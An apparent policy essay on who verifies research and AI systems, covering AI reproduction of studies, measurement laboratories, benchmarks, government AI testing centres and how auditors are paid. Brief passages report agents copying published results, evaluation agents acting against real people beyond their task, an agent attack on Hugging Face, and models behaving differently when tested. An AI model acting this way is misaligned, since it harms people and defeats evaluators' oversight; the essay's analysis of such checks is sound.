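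A successful rerun can still repeat a mistake, as rerunning Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet would have done. AI may also make people less likely to spot mistakes. In the 2024 trial, teams without AI found more major coding errors than AI-assisted teams. Agents can also cheat by copying a published result instead of reproducing it. Alizadeh and colleagues' tests included ten results that nobody could reproduce from the files provided. Claude Code recognised all ten when it saw only the files, but just 63% when it also had the paper, because it tended to copy the published number.

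Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, avoided this problem by hiding the results. They gave agents the data and a description of the methods for 48 papers, but not the original code. Depending on the system, 75% to 91% of the agents' estimates had the same sign as the published ones. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. Many discrepancies arose because the papers left out details, such as which value in the data stood for the Democratic Party. Such a failure is still useful, because it shows that a human reader couldn't have repeated the analysis from the paper either.

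### AI agents that try other methods

Reanalysis requires more judgement. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, had Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyse 180 studies from SCORE. Where it produced a usable estimate, it reached the original conclusion 80% of the time but closely matched the original effect size in only 24% of studies. In a subset that people had also reanalysed, the AI reached the original conclusion in 95% of studies and the people did so in 83%. The AI may have agreed more often because it was less independent, since it was given the paper and told to test a particular claim, while the people could choose their own approach.

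Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had AI agents list the reasonable ways to analyse a study, reject invalid ones and run the rest. They tried this on ten papers from a leading management journal, which cost $28 to $96 per paper. For two of the papers, none of the valid analyses gave a significant result in the published direction. Five papers claimed a robustness that their own data did not support. A comparable exercise by human teams in finance took about 27 years of work.

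However, other AI agents decided which analyses were valid, and they may have the same blind spots as the agents that ran them. Gao and Xiao also withheld the papers' titles to protect the original authors' reputations, so outsiders can't check the verdicts or avoid relying on the fragile results.

At these prices, journals could afford to reanalyse every paper that comes with data. By IFP's estimates, overturning a wrong paper with 50 expected citations saves about $109,000 of research. Suppose an AI reanalysis costs $100, an expert's time on the report costs $400, and together they expose one in ten of the wrong papers. The check would pay for itself if at least 5% of papers were wrong. In *The Replication Engine*, Brodeur and Barbarioli propose a system to automatically reproduce findings across many fields.

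AI does much less to cut the cost of collecting new data. Researchers still have to buy mice, recruit participants and wait for results. Few biomedical papers come with enough data and code for an AI to check, but where the data are available, a cheap reanalysis can help funders decide which studies to replicate. If a reanalysis raised the estimated chance that a paper with 200 expected citations was wrong from 11% to 33%, the return on a $75,000 replication would rise from about $0.75 to $2.25 per dollar spent.

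## National measurement laboratories and public testing of AI

Two laboratories that repeat the same experiment can compare their results only if a milligram is the same amount in both. National measurement laboratories ensure this by keeping a country's most accurate standards of mass, length, time and other quantities. They use these standards to calibrate other laboratories' instruments, which are then used to calibrate more instruments. Taxpayers have funded this kind of verification capacity for over a century, and several proposals for testing AI are modeled on it.

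### From pure cholesterol to a blood test

A hospital cannot tell from its own analyser's results whether the machine reads every patient's cholesterol 5% too high. To check, it relies on a chain of comparisons that, in the United States, begins at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Since 1967 NIST has sold highly purified cholesterol with a certificate of its purity.

NIST measures the cholesterol in frozen human serum by adding a known amount of cholesterol that contains a heavy form of carbon. A mass spectrometer then measures the ratio of ordinary to heavy molecules. Any loss during preparation removes both kinds in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the result. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a network of reference laboratories test their methods against standards like this serum. Manufacturers of hospital analysers compare their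 results with the network's, and hospitals calibrate their machines with material from the manufacturer.

| Step | Typical or permitted error |
|---|---|
| Purity of the cholesterol | 0.4% |
| Cholesterol in the frozen serum | About 1% |
| Reference laboratory | Bias up to 1%, random scatter up to 1% |
| Hospital test | Bias up to 3%, random scatter up to 3% |

A hospital test that only just meets the last standard can be wrong by as much as 8.9% (3% + 1.96 × 3%), and in a few cases by more. For a patient whose true level is 200 milligrams per decilitre, 8.9% is about 18 milligrams per decilitre either way.

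Independent uncertainties combine as

u = √(u₁² + u₂² + u₃² + …).

Uncertainties of 0.4%, 1% and 3% therefore give a total of 3.2%, barely more than the 3% from the last step alone. NIST's precision matters because a mistake at the top of the chain shifts every hospital's results in the same direction. Hospitals could not discover such a mistake by comparing their results, just as nine similar AI models cannot discover a shared error by voting. The CDC's older reference method gave results about 1.6% higher than NIST's. To catch such errors in their own work, national laboratories measure identical samples separately, and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures publishes the differences between their results.

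### Why governments paid for the laboratories

Germany founded the first large national measurement laboratory, the Physikalisch-Technische Reichsanstalt, in 1887. The industrialist Werner von Siemens had campaigned for it and donated land worth about half a million marks. As the head of a large electrical company, he had an unusually big stake in it. But an exact unit of electrical resistance took years of research and was as useful to his competitors as to him. They would also have had little reason to trust a standard that Siemens controlled.

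Britain followed with the National Physical Laboratory in 1900, after a committee led by the physicist Lord Rayleigh recommended it. The Treasury provided £12,000 for buildings and £4,000 a year, and expected the laboratory to earn much of its income from testing fees. American instrument makers were still sending equipment to Europe for calibration when Congress created the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, in 1901. In its early years the Bureau tested a shipment of light bulbs for the federal government, and about three-quarters failed.

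Estimates of the economic return depend on guesses about what would have happened otherwise. David Leech studied NIST's cholesterol standards in 2000 by asking manufacturers and laboratories what they would have had to spend without them. He found benefits of about $4.50 per dollar of cost. The figure leaves out most of the gain to patients, which could be large. Researchers at RTI International estimated in 2004 that small calibration errors in blood calcium tests could cost American health care between $60 million and $199 million a year. But NIST commissioned both studies, and an agency is more likely to commission studies of its successful programmes.

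### What taxes pay for and what fees pay for

NIST charges customers for reference materials and calibrations, while taxes pay for most of the research behind them. This makes economic sense because only one laboratory can use a given bottle of reference cholesterol, and NIST can withhold it from those who do not pay. The method for measuring cholesterol is useful to everyone, including laboratories that never buy a bottle. If the price of a bottle also had to cover the research, some small laboratories would stop buying, even though supplying them costs little.

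Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for 2026, including $1.2 billion for research and technical services, according to Federal Budget IQ. Funding for research and technical services may fall to $729.2 million in 2027, according to budget slides NIST presented in June 2026, although the slides also show $17.0 million more for AI.

Underwriters Laboratories shows that a testing laboratory can grow without tax funding. Insurance companies in Chicago began paying the engineer William Merrill to test electrical equipment in 1894. They covered fire losses in thousands of buildings, so they gained when he found faulty products. By about 1916, fees from manufacturers had replaced the insurers' support. Manufacturers paid because insurers and shops wanted to see the laboratory's label and local building codes called for it. The laboratory's commercial arm, UL Solutions, has been a publicly traded company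 since 2024.

A manufacturer that pays for its own product's test would prefer a lenient tester, so this arrangement depends on the test house valuing its reputation more than any one customer. It also limits what the public learns. UL lists the products that pass, but a company whose product fails can fix it or withdraw it without telling anyone, and nobody pays to test products whose makers don't want them tested.

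Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a body funded by the leading AI companies that would test models they submit voluntarily. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, objects that this would leave the companies in control of measuring their own products. Insurers that covered damage done by AI would have a stronger reason to pay for honest tests, but most wrong answers from AI never lead to a claim.

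### Why good AI tests wear out

Developers, buyers and governments compare AI models with benchmarks, sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that a good benchmark is a public good, because any number of people can rely on its scores and most never pay for it. A benchmark soon loses its value, unlike a method for measuring cholesterol. SuperGLUE, a successor to the GLUE language benchmark, was meant to be hard, but models outscored people on it within 18 months.

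In the paper's model, a system's score is

s = q + ξ + ε/B,

where q is the system's true quality, ξ is a systematic bias, ε is random noise and B is the validity of the benchmark. Each question adds to B according to how well it separates the best models:

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z).

Here θ is the question's difficulty and c is the ability of the best models. The function φ is largest when the two are equal, because a question that every model gets right or every model gets wrong doesn't show which model is better. The last term, z, ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much developers or their models have already been exposed to the question, perhaps through the training data.

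Suppose, for illustration, that random noise moves each score by about one point when a benchmark is new. The noise in the gap between two models is then about 1.4 points, so a three-point lead probably reflects a real difference. If model progress and leaked questions halve the benchmark's validity, the noise in the gap doubles to 2.8 points, and the same lead is only weak evidence of one. Leaks can also inflate some models' scores, and a longer test with the same leaks would not remove that bias.

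New questions must be hard enough to challenge the best models, and Esposito and Zhang expect their cost to rise ever faster because few experts can write them. They use pay data for more than 1,000 professionals on micro1, a platform that recruits experts for AI training and evaluation. The pay premium over people's main jobs was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This shows that difficult expert work costs more, but not that the cost of a useful question rises as AI improves. Some hard questions also don't need an author who knows the answer. For example, an open problem in mathematics can serve as a test if a proof checker can verify the solution, though few other fields have anything comparable.

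Underinvestment follows directly from the model's assumption that a benchmark's producer captures only part of its value. That assumption is reasonable, but Esposito and Zhang also point to the opposite problem. Companies have good reason to produce benchmarks that favour their own products, and they can do so by choosing what to include, without falsifying any score.

A benchmark is also less of a public good than its scores, because publishing its questions helps later developers train on them, which uses the benchmark up. Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend keeping current questions secret while publishing who wrote them, who governs the benchmark, how its staff look for leaks and when they retire old questions. A NIST programme from July 2026 adopts at least the secrecy. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the programme will grade models on exclusive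 data.

Developers could reasonably pay a fee for each run of such a test, as laboratories pay for a calibration. Fees are least likely to cover writing and renewing the questions, which resembles NIST's research.

### The American center

The US government set up an AI Safety Institute within NIST in 2023. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and, by the end of September 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

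The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). IFP puts the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it includes part of a loan from another federal fund. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year for each technical employee, $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave almost nothing for computing. None of the center's six teams was hiring at the end of September, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*.

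IFP estimates that the center needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it, while the request for 2027 is $27 million. IFP also says the United States would have to spend $850 million to match Britain as a share of total government spending. The $84 million is a better guide to what the center needs, because testing a model costs about the same whether the result serves Britain's 70 million people or America's 340 million.

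Developers give the center access voluntarily. In May it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and by then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, which lets evaluators see what a model could do if someone bypassed its restrictions.

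The public has seen few of the results. The center published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to stop publishing. In a letter that Senator Budd's office (2026) released that month, the Republican senator asked the White House to let publication continue where possible, because outside researchers build on the findings. ABC News reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. It also reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well.

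In June, a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the center in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). If passed, the bill would make the center harder to close, but it wouldn't by itself make the center's findings public.

### The confidential review framework

An executive order of June 2, 2026 created a second route for testing. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the order directs federal agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered". Developers of covered models can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the order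 rules out any mandatory licence.

The White House finished the framework for these reviews in August but did not publish it, although the order had not classified it. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Twenty-eight organisations, including Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity, asked for its release in a September 9 letter published by ARI (2026). They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller ones and leave Congress to write AI laws without seeing it.

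There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A list of attacks that a model can carry out would help attackers, and test questions would soon be useless if published. Neither reason applies to the rules on who gets tested, who does the testing and what the consequences are. In the terms of *The Benchmark Ceiling*, the government has hidden the procedure as well as the questions. The results are therefore at best a club good for officials and the companies involved.

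Taylor, who helped set up the American institute in 2023, wants CAISI to publish a second set of evaluations alongside the classified ones. He also wants federal agencies to try requiring such evidence from AI suppliers, starting with a few purchasing programmes. NIST has run a similar scheme for cryptographic products since 1995. Taylor points out that people trust cryptographic algorithms because they are published. However, publication doesn't weaken a good cipher, but a test question loses its value once a model has learned the answer.

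The framework also leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute found that recent open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier (AISI). Dangerous abilities that reviewers find in a closed model may therefore be freely available within about half a year.

### Britain and the European Union

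The British institute, AISI, is a directorate of the government's science department. It has advertised funding of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It publishes much of its research and gives away Inspect, a program for running AI evaluations, which several other national institutes use. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release.

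Britain's AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model. In September 2026 the White House asked leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Access resumed after 17 days. Even if Britain spends eight times as much as the United States, a decision in Washington can still stop it from testing a new model.

The European Union has the strongest legal powers of the three. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and access to a general-purpose model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. A scientific panel can alert the Commission's AI Office to possible dangers and advise on how to evaluate models. The EU appointed 60 independent experts to the panel in June (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). The panel has no laboratory of its own and its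 members have other jobs, so the AI Office and its contractors will do much of the testing.

### Companies that sell verification

Some of the people calling for more AI testing would profit from it. Taylor is chief executive of Axiomatic AI, which develops AI tools with formal checks for engineers, and his proposal includes "integrated formal reasoning checks". The platform micro1, which provided the pay data for *The Benchmark Ceiling*, earns money by supplying expert evaluators. Their arguments may still be right, but a funder should get cost estimates from somebody else.

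Governments also depend on such companies for the tests themselves. In October 2026 Scale AI, through a partnership with CAISSI, published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the chemistry risks of AI models (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). Scale sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, and Meta, which builds its own models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. A public laboratory could reduce this conflict of interest by having independent chemists review the questions and by adding secret questions that Scale has never seen.

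### Where the comparison with metrology fails

Cholesterol is a particular molecule, and chemists agree on what it means to measure it, but nobody has a comparable definition of "ability to carry out cyberattacks". IFP notes that a model's performance increasingly depends on the software around it, and that evaluators must try many setups and read hundreds of pages of output to see why a model failed. A model may do poorly only because the testers stopped trying new setups too soon.

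Agreement on a procedure can sometimes replace agreement on a quantity. Petrol's octane number, for example, is defined by burning the fuel in a standard test engine and comparing the result with reference blends. AI laboratories could similarly run the same test on an open model whose weights never change. If their scores differed, they would know they were running the test differently. Using the same model would make their results comparable, but it would not show that the test measures anything dangerous.

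Measurement standards also last much longer than AI benchmarks, which can become useless in two years. Until 2019 the kilogram was defined as the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris. Its custodians removed it from its vault only a few times in a century, for fear of wearing it down. Even so, its mass and those of its official copies diverged by about 50 micrograms, or 50 parts in a billion.

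An AI system can also act on the world while it is being tested, unlike a cylinder being weighed. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task required. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, limited the agents' internet access and added live monitoring. By October 1 it could resume most evaluations, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

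Finally, AI models can sometimes detect a test and behave differently, a problem that doesn't arise when a laboratory weighs a kilogram. Volkswagen exploited the same weakness in official emissions tests by programming diesel cars to detect them and reduce pollution until the test was over. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable instruments, on a contract worth less than $100,000 from a nonprofit. Anybody can rent a car and measure its exhaust, but an AI model's developer holds the records that best show how the model behaves in ordinary use.

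## Auditors and who pays them

In a third-party audit, a body that is neither the organisation nor its customer checks the organisation's claims against its private records. People who rely on those claims can rarely arrange an audit themselves. Each shareholder in a large company has the same reason as a hospital to leave the cost to others, and the company could refuse to let an auditor in. Since the 1930s, American law has dealt with both problems by requiring listed companies to publish audited accounts. The company has to open its books to the auditor and pay for the audit, so all its shareholders bear part of the cost.

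The weakness of having companies choose and pay their own auditors was clear from the start. At a Senate hearing in 1933, Senator Alben Barkley asked Arthur Carter, who represented New York's accountants, who audited the auditors. "Our conscience," Carter replied. Congress left auditing to private firms and did not change who chose or paid them.

Claimants sometimes pay the checker even where no law requires a check. Investors used to buy credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. In the early 1970s the rating agencies began charging borrowers instead, perhaps because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. Each borrower needed its own rating, so it couldn't free-ride, but it also wanted that rating to be high.

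An auditor with no conscience at all will report bad news honestly only if

d × L > r × V,

where d is the chance that somebody catches a false report, L is what the auditor then loses, r is the added chance that the client leaves after an honest one, and V is what the client's future business is worth. If V is $2 million, r is 50% and L is $5 million, the chance of getting caught has to exceed 20%. An auditor whose work nobody repeats faces a much smaller chance than that.

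### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Factories hired and paid the auditors, who were supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollution. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while the measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking them all.

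Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it for two years and left the rest under the old rules. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
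- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year the colleges also tested plants under the old system, which showed what auditors there had been doing. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors reported 7% of the plants as over the legal limit. The colleges found 59% over it. Auditors had favoured figures just below the limit, as the share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit shows:

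| | Auditors' reports | Colleges' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut that to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

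Six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far over the limit. Part of the estimate comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the readings were genuine. Honest audits would probably have reduced pollution much less under a regulator that never punished anyone.

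### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four parts, because every plant under the new system got the same package. Accuracy pay is a partial exception, since it started a year later. Reported pollution at these plants had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to trend when accuracy pay began. That suggests accuracy pay had a separate effect, but the estimate assumes that nothing else changed for those plants then.

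The evidence that re-checks helped is weaker. When a college had recently re-checked one of an auditor's clients, that auditor reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because the auditor now expected re-checks there too. Higher pay alone seems an unlikely explanation, since firms that earned more overall kept misreporting at the plants that paid them directly.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another, and the inequality shows why. Random assignment reduces r to nearly zero, since the plant can't dismiss the auditor, but an auditor could still save money by inventing the readings. Re-checks raise d. If each false report has a 20% chance of a re-check, an auditor who files ten has an 89% chance of at least one. But re-checks alone would leave auditors competing for clients who want lenient audits.

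J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat's regulator adopted guidelines in 2015 that require random assignment of auditors to plants. The experiment's funding arrangement is harder to copy, because the researchers raised the money for the central pool that paid the auditors. The experiment therefore did not test whether plants would accept a levy to fund the pool.

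### Enron and the oversight board

Financial audit has had the same conflict on a much larger scale. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron was keeping debts off its books through partnerships that its finance chief ran. In February 2001 Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. That November Enron cut its reported profits for the previous four years by almost $600 million, and in December it filed for bankruptcy.

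Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had far more to lose from a scandal than from losing Enron. But the partner in charge of the audit had built his career on that client. After Andersen staff shredded Enron documents, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm stopped auditing listed companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

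Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors, and made lead partners rotate every five years. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, and the Act did not require them to change audit firms regularly. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted such changes.

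The Act's main innovation was the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it can fine or ban them. Its budget for 2025 was about $400 million, roughly 40 times what the American center for AI testing receives. Listed companies and brokers pay nearly all of this through a compulsory fee, which for companies depends on market value. A company can't withhold the fee if it dislikes an inspection. The board still depends on politicians. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate dropped that provision.

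In 2024, inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 39% of the audits examined, down from 46% the year before. At the four largest American firms the share was 20%, down from 26%. These figures overstate how common bad audits are because the board concentrates on risky ones. A company's accounts may also be correct even when the audit was deficient. Inspections do seem to help. In a 2016 study of foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors in countries that allowed the board's inspections raised more warnings about their clients than auditors in countries that did not.

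Surprise matters in financial inspections, as it did in Gujarat. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired people from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board who obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff then went back over the paperwork for those audits. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 but kept its right to audit. With only four such firms left, a regulator would find it hard to close another.

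### Auditing AI developers

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose something similar for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, its decision-making and the AI it uses internally, because a model can do harm without ever going on sale. The proposal ranks audits by how much an auditor takes on trust:

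- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about particular systems.
- AAL-2 gives them more private information and a view of the company's risks as a whole. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach it soon.
- AAL-3 takes still less for granted, but nobody yet knows how to do it.
- AAL-4, also out of reach, would rule out any serious deception by the company.

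An AI model may change within days of an audit, whereas a company's accounts for last year stay the same. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when they no longer do. They also call for an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the accounting board. They are less definite about money. They want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and they say that alternatives to having the audited company pay urgently need to be explored. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or insure AI and would gain business from the proposal.

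Current practice often falls short even of careful testing from the outside. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators typically get days rather than weeks. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and Britain's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

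| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers | Very little | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Also see some internals, such as the probabilities behind each word | A substantial amount | A large gain in ability |
| AL3 | See all the internals and retrain the model | Nearly everything relevant | A decision on release that depends on the result |

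More access mainly helps evaluators avoid missing a danger, but it also lets them rerun tests that gave a false alarm. An evaluator with enough access could, however, leak a company's designs or unintentionally carry knowledge from one developer to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues think that supervised interfaces, document rooms and other safeguards from older industries can control most of this risk, though they would take up some of the developer's staff time.

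Testing also costs money. If a model does something dangerous on average once in 1,000 runs, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. At a hypothetical $20 a run, testing for that one kind of failure would cost $60,000.

The nonprofit evaluator METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Stan reported that the investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, which is more than IFP estimates a technical employee costs for a year. OpenAI supplied the credits for free. METR also did the work with a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack, so its tool could have shared some of that model's blind spots. None of this shows that METR softened its findings, but OpenAI could decline to supply credits for the next investigation, and few nonprofits could easily replace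 them.

### California's two laws

On September 9, 2026, California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors. One creates a state seal of approval for them, and the other requires them to register.

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Auditors who want the title "independent verification organisation" | Anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" |
| Deadline | Rules for awarding the title by January 1, 2028 | Register open by January 1, 2029 |
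| What is compulsory | Nothing for developers, and auditors need not apply | Auditors must register from January 1, 2029 |
| Payment | Clients may pay market rates, but not according to the result | Auditors pay a yearly fee to register |

*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the state until 2028 to write the rules, so the state might not have approved any auditors by then. The bill defines a covered audit as one that examines the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the bill a "voluntary flexible framework". A court hearing a claim that AI caused harm may consider an audit, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

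According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it, or audit a company if a financial or other tie would be expected to impair their judgement. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. In 2025 the responsible agency estimated that running an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If 100 auditors split a $5 million bill equally, each would pay $50,000, which would keep out many small ones.

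Gujarat's old system had several of these safeguards too, but they failed because clients could still choose a lenient auditor and nobody repeated the measurements. SB 813's rule on fees stops a client from paying more for a good result, but the client can still hire a different auditor next year. Whether the California scheme works better may depend on whether the state uses its power over auditors' titles to check samples of their work.

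The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed SB 813 for other reasons. In an August 25 letter, BSA (2026) argued that California was creating official auditors before deciding which uses of AI need an audit, that the bill set no minimum experience for auditors, and that AI standards should be international. It also warned that companies would feel obliged to buy "voluntary" audits in case they ended up in court. It preferred that companies assess their own risks, which would give outsiders no independent evidence.

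BSA has a point about the order of the steps, but waiting also has a drawback. Auditors take years to train, and a legislature that decides in 2030 to require audits would need people who can do them. Some demand already exists. In July, Illinois passed a law requiring yearly independent audits of major frontier developers (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). On September 16, a group of organisations including Consumer Reports asked the US Senate to make independent audits compulsory nationwide, in a letter published by ARI (2026).

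### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed another arrangement in a September 12 essay that called for slower progress in AI. Outside evaluators would work inside the leading AI companies to confirm that the companies were slowing down. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have about the same access as the company's own risk teams and could publish what they found. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary details, but not findings just because it disliked them.

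Critics expect the evaluators to lose their independence. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards, who called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, said that auditors who go for Friday drinks with the staff find it hard to criticise them. But he also said that auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents are no more use to them than none.

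Banking offers some evidence for the critics. American regulators have long kept examiners inside the largest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the economist David Beim to find out why its supervision had missed so much. One employee told him of seeing capture set in within three weeks on the job. Rotating the evaluators would help, as would having a second team, never based at the company, repeat a sample of the first team's tests.

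Embedded evaluators may also see a better-behaved model. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported in August that models behaved differently depending on who the user seemed to be. The differences were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI companies.

On September 18 more than 100 researchers and heads of evaluation organisations published their own terms in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want several such organisations embedded in each company, with the same access as its most trusted employees and a direct line to its board. Companies could delay publication of sensitive details only for a limited time. The evaluators could not belong to a developer, do other significant business with one or accept payment that depends on their findings. They would also need protection from lawsuits and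 some assurance that unflattering results won't end their funding. The letter leaves open where that funding would come from.

### Five ways to pay

| Who pays | Independence from the developer | Scale | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audited company | Weak, unless somebody else picks the auditor or repeats the work | Grows with the number of audits | Good, on the company's terms |
| A levy on all developers | Strong, if companies can't withhold it or choose the auditor | Large | Needs a legal right of entry |
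| The state | Strong, but exposed to politicians | Depends on the budget | Can be compulsory |
| Insurers | Fairly strong for losses they cover | Grows with the insurance market | A condition of the policy |
| Philanthropy | Strong, unless donors have ties to developers | Small | Whatever companies allow |

Evidence from credit ratings supports the low mark for client fees. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

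A levy comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. If developers with combined revenue of $100 billion a year paid 0.1% of it, the levy would raise $100 million, enough to pay the computing costs of 250 inquiries like METR's. It would also share the cost among all the companies that benefit when the public can trust AI. The levy has to be compulsory, because a company that gives voluntarily can stop after a bad report. A levy alone does not give auditors access to developers.

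Random assignment would be harder to copy in AI auditing. Between 34 and 42 audit firms took part in the Gujarat experiment each year, all trained to make the same measurements. Only a handful of organisations can test a leading AI model in depth, and one that specialises in biological weapons can't replace one that specialises in cyberattacks. An independent body, rather than the developer, could still choose the auditor for each job.

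Insurers and donors can pay for checks before any law requires them. Donors can also support checks on harm that never leads to an insurance claim, though they rarely commit funding for more than a few years.

### The case against compulsory audits

Compulsory audits can cost more than they are worth, especially for small companies, because much of the cost does not depend on company size. Congress accepted this in 2010, when it permanently exempted listed companies worth less than $75 million from audits of their financial controls. Compulsory audits for AI could strengthen the largest developers, which can spread the cost over more customers.

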